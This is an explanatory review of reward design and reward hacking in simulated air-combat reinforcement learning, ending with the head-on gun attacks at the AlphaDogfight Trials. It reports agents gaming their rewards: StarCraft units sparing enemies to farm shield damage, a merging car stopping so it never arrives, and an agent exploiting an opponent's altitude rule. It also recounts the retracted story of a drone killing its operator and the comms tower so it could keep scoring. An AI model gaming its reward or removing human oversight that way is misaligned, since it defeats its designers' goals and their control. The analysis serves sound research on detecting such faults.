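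There is a strong case for self-play in dogfighting. The two sides have equal aircraft and opposite goals, so a copy of the agent is always a suitable opponent, and it improves as the agent does. No pilot has to describe or score good flying, and the agent can find tactics that reward shaping might have ruled out.

However, DeMay and colleagues do not report a comparison with a shaped agent. The AlphaDogfight results don't provide one either, because Lockheed Martin's agent used both self-play and shaping. Elo ratings only compare agents that have fought one another, so a group of agents can keep improving by that measure while sharing a weakness that an outside agent would exploit.

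Better figures are available for curricula. In *Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Källström and Heintz had two simulated aircraft visit three points in a circle with a radius of 20 km. An aircraft received a reward of 50 for each point it reached and lost 1 per second. The curricula began with a radius of 5 km and enlarged it in three stages, while the reward stayed the same.

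| Training | Reward on the full 20 km task |
|---|---|
| 20 km from the start | −587 |
| 5 km only | −454 |
| 10 km only | −404 |
| Best curriculum | −146 |
| Other two curricula | −177 and −185 |

An episode lasts at most 300 seconds, so two aircraft that find nothing score −600. The agents without a curriculum scored −587, which means they reached about one point in every four episodes, and they did not improve over 50,000 episodes of training. With the curriculum, agents learned from the same sparse reward without any hint about how to search.

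Agents that trained only on the smallest, easiest area did worse on the full task than those that trained on the middle one, perhaps because they never had to divide the work. The designers had to choose when to enlarge the area and by how much. All three schedules they tried worked, and the differences between them were small compared with the variation in the results. But a dogfight has no measure of difficulty as obvious as distance is in a search.

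Self-play needs many simulated fights, which matters less when the simulation runs much faster than real time, as APL's did. The larger drawback is that two tactics that win equally often get the same score, so nobody can tell from the reward which one the agent will learn.

### Imitating an expert

An expert who can't express a skill in numbers may still be able to demonstrate it. In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024) combined demonstrations with trial and error. Their agent has to chase a target, keep it within 15 degrees of its own line of flight for five seconds, and hit it with its only missile.

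One method adds a second training goal to TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This goal is for the agent to act as an expert did in situations taken from recordings of the expert. In the best version, the goal counts only where the algorithm estimates that the expert's action is better than the agent's own, so the agent can stop imitating the expert once it has found something better.

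| Method | Target flies straight | Target weaves | Target circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error, TD3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Trial and error, soft actor-critic | 99% | 98.5% | 76% |
| Imitation alone | 100% | 73% | 65% |
| TD3 with imitation | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |

The figures are success rates, averaged over the best results from four runs. Imitation alone did poorly when the target turned. Small errors take the aircraft into situations missing from the recordings, and the errors then grow. Trial and error gives the agent practice in recovering from them.

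The improvement over plain TD3 is very large, but switching to soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Lockheed Martin used, helped almost as much against two of the three targets without any demonstrations.

The demonstrations were also unusually easy to collect. They came from 20 successful flights by a scripted autopilot, against targets that never reacted to the agent. A human pilot would need more time, would fly less consistently, and would have to show how to handle an opponent that fights back. Imitation did not replace shaping, because the reward still included hand-written penalties for distance, angle, altitude and wasted missiles. Each run took up to 18 hours, about the same as the capture-the-flag experiments.

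Imitation has an advantage when an opponent should fly like the pilots of a particular air force. A designer can compare the trained agent with recordings of those pilots, which contain habits the pilots might never think to mention, but also their mistakes.

### Priorities that an instructor can change

Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer Generated Forces using Open-Source Software*, point out that opponents used in training can become outdated when aircraft or training needs change, because instructors have to explain to engineers what they want, often more than once. The right opponent also depends on the trainee, so one fixed reward is unlikely to suit every trainee.

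Their study of agent coordination tests a way to leave some of the decision to the instructor. A strike aircraft approaches a defended target with an escort that jams the defenders' radar. The aircraft are safest when they are in formation and lined up with the target, but lining up takes time. The reward at each step is

θ × time + (1 − θ) × safety + progress towards the target

where θ sets the priority of speed over safety. Before each training episode, the program picks θ at random between 0.2 and 0.8 and gives it to the policy as an input. The policy learns how to fly for each setting, and an instructor can choose one later without any retraining.

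Raising θ from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced the average time penalty from 396 to 339 but worsened the safety score from −358 to −485. In one example, the cautious pair lined up before entering the defended area and took 179 seconds, while the fast pair went in before lining up properly and took 141 seconds. With a learning algorithm that trained each aircraft separately, the same change in θ reduced the time penalty only from 347 to 338.

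This approach suits cases where people disagree about weights or want to change them often. Lockheed Martin's two shooters differ only in their gun snap weights, so one adjustable policy might have covered both, as well as the weights in between. It would have had to learn a wider range of behaviour, but the team would have trained it only once.

The instructor can only choose among objectives that the designers have already written. Källström and Heintz still had to write a formula for safety and scale the terms by hand so that none dominated. They tested three settings of θ. Settings outside the training range could produce unpredictable behaviour. Someone also has to check the behaviour across the whole range, because a policy that is sound at 0.2 and 0.8 may not be at 0.5.

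### Rewards written by language models

A language model can draft a reward function from a plain-language description and revise it based on the training results. This addresses the slow exchange between instructors and engineers and takes little of an expert's time. A model can also try combinations of reward terms that a designer wouldn't have the patience to test.

Saving human time this way takes more computing, because each candidate reward normally needs its own training run. At 16 hours per run, ten candidates take about a week on one machine. Some of Lockheed Martin's behaviours trained for a month, and at that rate ten candidates would take about ten months unless they ran in parallel. Checks on recorded flights, like those in the CARD system, can reject some candidates before training.

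Judging the result is harder. The robot arm in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) that scored well while hurting its patient came from a system of this kind. A system that revises rewards by score alone would have kept that policy. A combat agent could also gain points by flying in a way no pilot would accept.

A designer who doesn't need a particular fighting style can limit the risk by letting the model write only a potential function, as Hounwanou and colleagues did.

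### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in the kind of work they require from experts and in how much a designer can know before training.

| Method | Experts supply | Main computing cost | Predictable before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward terms | Preferences, weights and reviews | Repeated runs to balance the terms | The intended style, but few side effects |
| Self-play with a curriculum | A series of tasks | Very many simulated fights | Little about the tactics |
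| Imitation with reinforcement learning | Recorded flights | About one ordinary run | Resemblance to the expert in familiar situations |
| Adjustable priorities | A formula for each objective | One broader run, plus tests across the range | The direction in which each setting pushes |
| Rewards written by a language model | A description and reviews | One run per candidate | Very little until someone has read the formula |

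The agent's purpose matters more than any of these drawbacks. Källström and Heintz, who interviewed experienced pilots, recommend frequent, detailed rewards for an opponent that must follow a doctrine. They recommend sparse, abstract rewards for an opponent that should challenge experts and expose flaws in human tactics, because detailed rewards could bias it towards what people already do. A designer who wants both kinds of opponent should probably train two agents.

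It also helps to find out why the plain reward fails before adding to it. If the agent almost never scores, a curriculum or a shaping term can give it something to learn from. If it scores but luck hides which decisions were good, it needs a steadier measure of the same outcome, such as Toubman's kill probability. The Doom agent's designers solved a different problem by improving what it could recognise. Adding a preference about style would not have helped in any of these cases.

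Any shaped agent should be compared with an unshaped one trained for the same length of time against the same opponents. Without that comparison, Kliem and Dasgupta would have seen that their defender learned quickly, but not that its final score was 20% lower. Running the comparison with more than one learning algorithm is also useful. If Li and colleagues had tried only TD3, they could easily have concluded that the task was nearly impossible without an expert.

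## How shaped rewards produce unintended tactics

Comparing an agent with an unshaped one can show that a shaped reward made it worse, but not why. Often the agent has learned an unintended tactic, a way of fighting that earns reward but that its designers did not want or foresee. If the tactic earns high reward while failing the reward's purpose, researchers call it reward hacking.

In simulated combat, unintended tactics can come from bonuses that add up over time, penalties that discourage fighting, weaknesses in the training opponent, or conflicting reward terms. Each cause leaves different signs in the training records.

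### Bonuses that reward a longer fight

An agent that earns a bonus at every step can lose reward by winning, because a win ends the fight and stops the bonus. For Lockheed Martin's shooters, this incentive has only been calculated from the published equations, but agents in the strategy game StarCraft II acted on it.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, most of them first-hand. In one, researchers trained teams of StarCraft units to win small battles and rewarded them for damage to the enemy's health or shields. When facing the Protoss, a race whose shields regenerate, the agents learned to leave damaged units alive, wait for their shields to recover, and attack again.

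The reward function and the regenerating shields together caused this behaviour. If shields did not grow back, each enemy could absorb only a fixed amount of damage, and the agents would have had to destroy every enemy to collect all of the reward. The boat-racing game CoastRunners had a similar problem. Its targets reappear after a boat hits them, so an agent trained on the game's score circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

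This fault usually shows up as a rising return without more wins, often with longer fights. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, call one version of it reward flooding. Their program flags a training run if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent completes fewer than 20% of its tasks. They treat the flag as a warning rather than proof, and it gave false alarms for running robots, which have no clear point of success. A dogfight has a clear outcome, so the same check could work there with different thresholds.

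Some published air combat rewards would create this incentive if reused carelessly. *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) gives an agent up to 1 point per step for being 10 to 100 metres behind its opponent and pointing at it, because the aim is to follow the opponent for as long as possible. In a hypothetical gun fight with the same reward, a kill bonus of 50 and a discount factor of 0.99, a perfect pursuit that never ended would return 100, so the agent would earn more by following its target than by shooting it.

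Penalties at every step have the opposite effect, because they give an agent a reason to end a fight that is going badly. Under the same 2023 reward, an aircraft loses up to 1 point for each step with an opponent on its tail and 1 point for a collision. If a collision ends the episode, the pursued aircraft would lose less by ramming its pursuer than by being followed for two more steps at the maximum penalty. This is also a calculation, not an observed behaviour.

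Designers sometimes anticipate ramming. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) rewards an agent for hitting its target with a missile but not for bringing it down by ramming. However, the agent also loses reward at every step for its distance from the target and for pointing away from it. A collision that ended the episode would stop those losses, so the agent may still have some incentive to ram.

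### Penalties that teach an agent not to fight

An agent can reduce a penalty for damage or wasted shots by fighting better or by not fighting, which is usually easier to learn. In one documented case, early Doom agents never fired under a large ammunition penalty.

A small penalty can have the same effect at the start of training. In their three-dimensional simulation, Selmonaj and colleagues deduct 0.1 points for each shot an aircraft fires while it learns to get behind its opponent. Suppose a designer used this penalty to train an attacker. If a kill earned 5 points and an untrained agent made a kill with one shot in 100 (both figures are invented for illustration), the average shot would earn 0.05 points and lose 0.1, so training would discourage firing before the agent had learned to aim. Firing would bring a net gain once more than one shot in 50 succeeded, but an agent that has stopped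 firing gets no practice.

Heavy penalties for losing can also make an even fight unattractive. In their two-dimensional study, Selmonaj and colleagues deliberately set the penalties above the reward for a kill, so that an aircraft that shot down two opponents and then left the area would still end with a net loss. Suppose a kill earns 1 point and being shot down loses 2 points. An aircraft with even odds would lose half a point per fight on average. It would have to win more than two-thirds of its fights to do better than one that stayed away.

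That could explain caution when the odds are poor, but not why some of their aircraft fled from opponents they greatly outnumbered.

The reward for a draw also affects tactics. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives 1,000 points for a victory, −1,000 for a defeat and 0 for anything else. Leaving the other reward terms aside, an agent likely to lose more often than it wins would score higher by letting time run out. *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024), an open-source simulation of combat beyond visual range, gives −1 both for being shot down and for running out of time. An agent therefore gains little by avoiding the fight, although discounting still makes a late defeat count less than an early one.

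An agent penalised for shooting can still score well if the game also rewards other things. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to play Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies. They rewarded the plane for staying alive and for shooting as little as possible, then checked the game's own score. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing. But agents with larger networks typically flew better and lasted longer, which raised their scores because the game also gives points for passing checkpoints. A dogfight has no checkpoints, so an agent that avoids shooting has few other ways to win.

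Fewer shots, more draws and greater distances between the aircraft are signs of avoidance, but none is conclusive. *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning* (2018) reports that its units tended to move to the edge of the map to avoid enemies, but they had also learned to hit and run, a standard tactic in the game. Designers therefore have to check whether a retreat leads to a later attack.

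### Weaknesses of the training opponent

An agent can also learn an unintended tactic from a reward with no obvious fault. Han, Cheng and Lv (2024) describe such a tactic, which they named "Dive and Chase", in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight*.

The agent flies a simulated F-16. Once per second it chooses one of eight standard manoeuvres, such as tracking the opponent, climbing or looping. It earns 20 points if the opponent is destroyed or crashes, and loses 20 if it fails. It also earns smaller amounts for damage and for a good angle on the opponent. None of the reward terms includes altitude.

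The scripted opponent follows rules in a fixed order. The first, a protection rule, makes it climb whenever it is below 1,000 metres. If an aircraft is about to get behind it, its escape rule makes it loop upwards or pull down through a half-loop. When it is far from its target, it may use a yo-yo, which is a climb that trades speed for height or a dive that trades height for speed. Otherwise it tracks the agent.

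In the recorded example, both aircraft start at 5,000 metres. For the first 110 seconds, the agent repeatedly chooses manoeuvres that lose height, and the opponent follows it down. Near 1,000 metres, the protection rule makes the opponent break off and climb, and the agent turns in behind it. The opponent comes down again, has to climb again, and then loops to escape. The agent loops at the same moment, stays behind it and wins after 169 seconds. The simulation counts an aircraft as crashed only below 10 metres, so the rule made the opponent climb while it was still far above the crash height.

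Han and colleagues then removed the opponent's rules in different combinations and flew 400 fights against each version. The table shows five of the eight versions.

| Opponent's rules besides tracking | Agent's wins | Agent's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Protection, escape and yo-yo, as in training | 85.75% | 9.25% |
| Protection and escape | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| Protection only | 70.75% | 15.25% |
| Escape and yo-yo | 55.75% | 31.25% |
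| None | 54% | 30.5% |

Without the protection rule, which keeps the opponent away from the ground, the agent's win rate falls by 30 percentage points and it loses more than three times as often. Chance can't explain a gap that large over 400 fights. One might have expected the agent to win more often, since an opponent that no longer avoids the ground should crash more.

Han and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to use the height protection. The recorded fight supports this conclusion, but the table alone does not prove it. An opponent that keeps breaking off to climb may be easier for any agent to beat, even one trained without the rule. Training a second agent against the opponent without height protection would show how much of the gap came from learning, but Han and colleagues did not do this. The agent also dives to gain speed and turn faster in fights where the protection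 rule does not apply, so a dive alone is not evidence that it is using the rule.

Agents can exploit a weakness that no programmer wrote. In another account collected by Dharna and colleagues, researchers trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting, and it could even make fireballs disappear as they formed, though neither trick is possible in the real game.

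A win rate that drops sharply when one of the opponent's rules changes is a sign that the agent's tactic exploits that opponent's habits. Whether this is a fault depends on the agent's purpose. Scukins and colleagues wanted to find ways of beating an enemy whose behaviour is already known, so they trained an agent against a single scripted opponent, always from the same starting positions. For that purpose, a tactic that exploits the enemy's habits is desirable.

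### Sensible terms that conflict

Reward terms that work well separately can do harm when combined. For example, the chase reward and edge penalty for Kliem and Dasgupta's capture-the-flag robot at first worked better separately than together against the hard attacker.

*BVR Gym* shows why it matters how a reward combines its terms. In one of its tasks, an aircraft has to evade two missiles launched from different places. Turning away from one can expose it to the other, and the trained agent kept less distance from the missiles than when it faced only one. The reward is the smaller of the two miss distances. Adding the distances instead would give 10 points to a hypothetical flight in which one missile missed by 10 km and the other hit, but only 8 to one in which both missed by 4 km. Taking the smaller distance gives these flights 0 and 4 points.

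Reward terms can also conflict when they apply at the same time. The reward in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* includes a bonus for pointing at the enemy and a penalty while a missile is approaching. Pilots usually evade a distant missile by descending and flying away from where it was launched, but an agent that did this would lose the bonus.

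Suppose, for example, that the bonus for pointing at the enemy is 1 point per step, the discount factor is 0.95, and the missile will hit in 100 steps unless the aircraft turns away. Defeat loses the agent 1,000 points, but discounting reduces this to about 6. Pointing at the enemy until the missile hits is worth about 20, so the agent earns more by flying on. With 50 steps left, the discounted loss is about 77 points and the bonus is worth about 18, so turning away is better, but it may be too late to outrun the missile. The missile penalty does not change this comparison if it is the same whichever way the aircraft flies. These numbers are not from the paper, which does not report late evasion.

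A designer can see this kind of conflict by plotting each reward term separately, because the total reward may rise steadily while one term improves at the expense of another.

### When one reward can be hacked relative to another

More careful wording of the terms cannot rule out all of these problems. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the phenomenon and proved how hard it is to exclude. Let J₁(π) be the average return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its average return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

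J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A change of policy can raise the return an agent is trained on while lowering the return its designer intended. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change that raises the reward reduces the number of clean rooms. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot gets more reward by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms.

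The Conservative Shooter's reward is hackable because, by the earlier calculation, a two-second attack from long range that fails to destroy the opponent can earn more than a quick win.

Their main theorem covers all policies, including those that choose actions partly at random. Over this set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some change in those frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other. The same result holds for the set of policies close to the best. For a finite set of policies that behave differently, however, there is always an unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the original. Its ranking differs from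 the original's only in which policies are tied.

Potential-based shaping meets this strict condition, but a term that expresses a fighting style can't, because it is there to change the ranking.

The theorem shows only that hacking is possible, as Skalse and colleagues stress. They call their definition arguably too strict because it counts a reward as hackable even if the only problem is an excellent tactic that earns little reward and that training would never find.

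*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what designers worry about. The definition requires that the designer's reward and the true goal tend to rise and fall together under a reference policy. Hacking occurs if training on the designer's reward then produces a policy that does worse on the true goal than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that a reward corrected by its method is not hackable.

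Whether an agent has hacked its reward depends on the reference it is compared with. An agent that wins 60% of its fights has not done so if the reference is a scripted pilot that wins 40%, but it may have if the reference is an agent that was trained without shaping and wins 70%.

### More capable agents and misspecified rewards

A reward that works for a weak agent may fail for a stronger one. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 with nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment, and in the video game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their networks, and measured how well they did on both the flawed reward and the true goal. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true goal. In four of those cases the decline was sudden, as the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

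One agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road. This kept the average speed high because the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but the stopped car never arrived.

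The flaws in the rewards were not obvious, because in most cases the rewards still rose and fell with the true goal, even in agents that had learned to exploit them. Results also got worse with more precise control in the traffic simulation and with longer training in Riverraid. This suggests that designers of combat agents should recheck the reward whenever they enlarge the network, train for longer or give the agent finer control. But four of the nine flawed rewards caused no decline, so greater capability does not always lead to worse results.

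In 2026, Wang and colleagues found the same problems when language models wrote the rewards. They gave agents small puzzles, such as finding a key to open a door. In one puzzle, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% after a language model wrote a reward and revised it using training results. Much of the gain seems to have come from giving the model a list of common faults. When they gave the same list to a model that wrote its reward in one attempt, revised rewards had no statistically clear advantage over that model's rewards in any of six comparisons.

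The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward hacking a practical daily issue. But *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the published examples as typically harmless, which is partly because they come from games and simulations.

### The drone that "killed its operator"

The best-known story of reward hacking in a combat system is about events that never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in 2023. The society's conference report, which Willison (2023) quoted, presented it as a "simulated test". In the story, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final permission for each attack.

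In Hamilton's account, quoted in Verdict, the operator sometimes refused permission to kill a threat, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, he said in remarks covered by Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

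The story spread widely on social media, and some news outlets reported it as fact. On June 2 the society added a correction saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson said that the service had run no such simulation. Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", because he considered the outcome plausible anyway. Full Fact could not independently check which simulations the Air Force had run, and found no details of who devised the thought experiment (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

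The story therefore isn't evidence of what any trained agent has done, but it illustrates a real difficulty. Penalizing one unwanted action leaves other routes to the same reward open. After the designers of the StarCraft agents stopped them from exploiting shields, the agents found a way to exploit the simulator.

Even as a thought experiment, the scenario depends on several assumptions. The simulation would have to include an operator and a tower that the drone could attack, and the drone would have to attack them by chance often enough to learn that doing so earned more points. The AlphaDogfight simulation had no operator or tower. The drone would also have to earn points for any attack the operator did not refuse. If it earned points only for attacks the operator had explicitly approved, killing the operator or cutting the link would stop it from earning any more.

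### Telling a discovery from a fault

Some unforeseen tactics are improvements. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo won its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol after playing a move that looked like a mistake to experts. The poker program Libratus beat top professionals in 2017 while making enormous bets into small pots, which strong players had associated with bad play. Such bets then became more common at high stakes. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same process finds both such strategies and loopholes. Designers who remove every unforeseen tactic will also lose the useful ones.

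They can use three questions to tell a discovery from a fault:

1. Does the tactic improve the task score, or only the shaped reward?
2. Does it still work against opponents that fly differently, including some that have seen it before?
3. Does it still work when the designers change details of the simulation that differ from reality?

Agents can score well on a task without learning to fight well. In early StarCraft experiments without reward shaping, the agents' results improved and the researchers thought that training was going well. When they watched the battles, they saw that the units had learned to run out of the area where the agents controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought competently. This tactic would be useless anywhere else.

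| Tactic | Better task score | Works against other opponents | Works without the simulator's quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus's large bets | Yes | Yes | Yes, in real poker |
| Letting shields regrow | No | Only if their shields regrow | Not relevant |
| Leaving the controlled area | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Dive and Chase | Yes | Much less well | Not tested |

Libratus's bets are clearly a discovery, because its human opponents could not counter them even though they received a record of all its hands at the end of each day.

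Dive and Chase is harder to classify. It depends heavily on one rule, the opponent's minimum altitude of 1,000 metres, which makes it a fault in an agent meant to fight all kinds of opponents. But real pilots also avoid the ground, and in training they often have to stay above a hard deck, so forcing an opponent down towards its limit could be a sound tactic. Han and colleagues could test this by changing the limit to, say, 300 or 2,000 metres, and by flying the agent against a pilot who knows the tactic. If the agent adjusted the height of its dive to the new limit, it would have learned something general about opponents with a minimum altitude.

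A tactic can pass all three tests and still be unsuitable. An instructor may need an opponent that follows a particular doctrine, and a safety pilot may refuse to sit in an aircraft that flies straight at another one. The designers then have to write that requirement into the reward or the rules, because a higher win rate does not ensure it. The head-on attacks at the AlphaDogfight Trials raise questions about both suitability and how far a tactic depends on the simulation.

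## The head-on gun attacks at the AlphaDogfight Trials

Heron Systems won the AlphaDogfight Trials with a tactic that training rules forbid human pilots to use. Its agent, Falco, turned straight towards its opponent at the start of a fight, kept its gun aimed at the opponent as the two aircraft closed, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, reported that Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Falco scored 213 kills against other computer-controlled aircraft and lost 16 times.

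Heron had not programmed this attack. Whether it was a discovery or a fault depends on what caused it and whether those causes exist outside the simulation.

### The final and the human pilot

Pope and colleagues, whose Lockheed Martin agent lost the final to Falco 16–4, report that in most fights their agent did not survive the first exchange of fire, but Falco had only a little health left when it won. Lockheed Martin's agent scored 7% more gun snaps, but from farther away, so each did less damage. Inside 800 feet, it tended to break off to prepare for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. When Lockheed Martin's agent survived the first exchange, it could usually gain and keep the better position.

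Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, gave a similar explanation in Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. Both aircraft did damage at the same time, and Falco gained whenever its opponent's nose drifted out of the narrow cone. Bell credited Falco's smoother control, as it adjusted its controls about 10 times per second while many of its rivals seemed to adjust theirs 50 times.

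Falco then fought "Banger", an instructor with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, and won the first four fights quickly. In the fifth, Banger evaded the early head-on passes and took the fight down towards the hard deck. This might have worked in the earlier trials, when Heron's agents hit the deck in almost half of their defensive situations. But Falco stayed above the deck and won. Colin Price, a Navy F/A-18 squadron commander writing in The War Zone, put the total at 15 valid gun attacks by Falco and none by Banger.

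Lockheed Martin's agent used the same tactic as Heron's, taking shots from head on and from the side in its own 5–0 win over a pilot.

### Why pilots avoid head-on attacks

The U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, a training text, tells pilots to keep a 500-foot bubble around their aircraft and to assume the other pilot does not see them. It sets a minimum range of 1,000 feet for tracking a target with the gun and prohibits head-on gun attacks. Another U.S. Navy text prohibits gun attacks within 45 degrees of the opponent's nose, to avoid mid-air collisions.

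The U.S. Air Force has similar limits, and its *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), which contains the air-to-air training rules, makes compliance mandatory. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the trials for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely" the 500-foot limit and the limit on firing angles.

Some of the reasons for avoiding these attacks also apply in war. The Center for Public Integrity notes that a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris. Price adds that a head-on gun attack would probably miss even if pilots could practise it, because the target is within range for only about three seconds.

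But the bubble is a training rule. After stating it, the U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* warns, "In the real world, though, you must consider your adversary," and gives the example of a head-on pass against an opponent whose weapons work from the front.

### Damage in a head-on pass

The contest's damage formula shows how much damage an agent would have given up by following these rules. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at constant speed, with perfect aim. The damage rate rises as they close, until they are 500 feet apart and the gun stops counting. The table shows the share of the damage available in one pass that an aircraft has done by the time it breaks off. These shares are the same at any constant speed.

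| Distance at which the aircraft breaks off | Share of the available damage |
|---|---|
| 2,000 ft | 16% |
| 1,000 ft, the Navy's minimum for gun tracking | 64% |
| 800 ft, where Lockheed Martin's agent tended to break off | 77% |
| 500 ft, the inner limit of the simulated gun | 100% |

At an assumed closing speed of 1,100 feet per second, or about 325 knots for each aircraft, each would have lost 88% of its health by the time they were 800 feet apart. If one then broke off while the other held its aim, the aircraft still aiming would win about 0.13 seconds later, with 12% of its health left. This closely resembles what Pope and colleagues saw in the final.

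The near-collisions also follow from the formula. At the same speed, the aircraft cover the last 500 feet in 0.45 seconds. Even a 9 g turn moves an aircraft only about 30 feet sideways in that time, so an agent that keeps shooting until its gun damage stops counting at 500 feet will pass very close to its target. To miss an opponent that doesn't turn by 500 feet, it would have to start turning about 2,000 feet away and lose roughly 84% of the damage.

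### Weighing the possible causes

The attack was effective because the damage formula counted a hit from the front as fully as one from behind. The formula also made the shot easier than it would be with a real gun. Price notes that a pilot has to judge range and lead (how far ahead of the target to aim) and decide when to fire, all while avoiding a collision. In the simulation, an agent only had to point its nose at the target. But all eight teams competed under the same formula, so it can't explain why Heron's agent was best at the attack.

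Perfect information made such precise aim possible. At 500 feet, an error of nine feet in the opponent's position is enough to miss the cone. In Aviation Today (2020), Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who co-hosted the event, called Falco's aim "superhuman" but cautioned that no real aircraft has perfect information about its opponent. Having this information probably explains part of Falco's advantage over Banger, who had to follow the opponent through a virtual-reality headset, but it doesn't explain the result against Lockheed Martin's agent, which received the same data.

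Heron's reward design is harder to judge because the company appears never to have published it. The closest public account is Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) with Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president. Darcey called the reward "very simple" and said it used the track angle, the distance to the target and "some other things built off of that", but he gave no formulas or weights. DIGIT, a technology news site, mentions "several undisclosed innovations" in the training.

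If the unnamed terms in Heron's reward didn't include the adverse angle, the reward would resemble those used for Lockheed Martin's two shooters, which score a shot from the front the same as one from behind. Such a reward allows head-on attacks but doesn't encourage them.

According to Darcey, competition between agents favoured head-on gun attacks. Heron trained a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. As the agents got better at ordinary manoeuvring, they became hard to hit and many fights ended in draws. The agents that then ranked highest had learned to start with a head-on shot, and to create further chances for one if the opponent avoided it. Heron picked its winner from these agents.

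This explanation fits the other evidence, including the high value of a head-on pass under the damage formula. But Darcey presented it as the team's belief, and Heron has not published an experiment that tests it, such as retraining the league with a damage formula that ignores hits from the front.

Nobody has said publicly what penalty, if any, a collision carried. Pope and colleagues don't mention collisions among the ways a fight can end. Falco's habit of veering away doesn't prove there was a penalty, because an agent gains nothing by pointing at its target inside 500 feet and has to turn for the next pass anyway. A penalty might not have changed much. If a collision destroyed both aircraft and the agent's reward weighted both losses equally, the penalty for losing its own aircraft would cancel the reward for destroying its opponent's.

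There is also no sign that either finalist's reward included training rules or debris. Lockheed Martin's published reward functions have no such terms. Its agent broke off earlier than Falco, but its developers don't attribute this to caution about collisions. They suspect that training with tenfold health taught the agent to value its next position over immediate damage, and that hiding the opponent's health from it led it to give away near victories. Another possible cause is that the agent's reward for a shot falls quickly inside 1,000 feet.

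Pope and colleagues suggest that their agent could become a trustworthy wingman where self-preservation matters most. But if its caution was an accident of training, changing the health setting or the range factor could remove it.

The contest's scoring and the selection of agents by their wins seem to explain the tactic best, with perfect information making it practical. The case differs from most examples of reward hacking because the mismatch was between the contest's score and what pilots want from an aircraft. A record of wins would have exposed the StarCraft agents that let shields regrow, but Falco's attack won fights, so the same record would have shown only success.

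### A neglected tactic or a product of the simulation

Some pilots see value in the tactic. Price writes that the goal whenever two fighters meet is to shoot first, and that training can obscure this because practice fights continue after both sides have fired. Banger told Aviation Week that training habits had left him uncomfortable with head-on positions, "and the AI would exploit that". He also said that in combat he "would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot", meaning a shot from in front of the enemy.

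Falco didn't depend entirely on this attack. According to Darcey, Banger and Lockheed Martin's agent avoided the head-on pass in some fights, and Falco got behind them by ordinary manoeuvring.

It also held up fairly well against an opponent who had time to study it. Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* (2021) describes five fights in early 2021 between Falco and Sungho, the winner of an online dogfighting tournament. Sungho lost the first several fights but adapted and shot Falco down once, the first kill by a human. Heron said that Sungho had learned during the contest, a human ability that its agent lacked.

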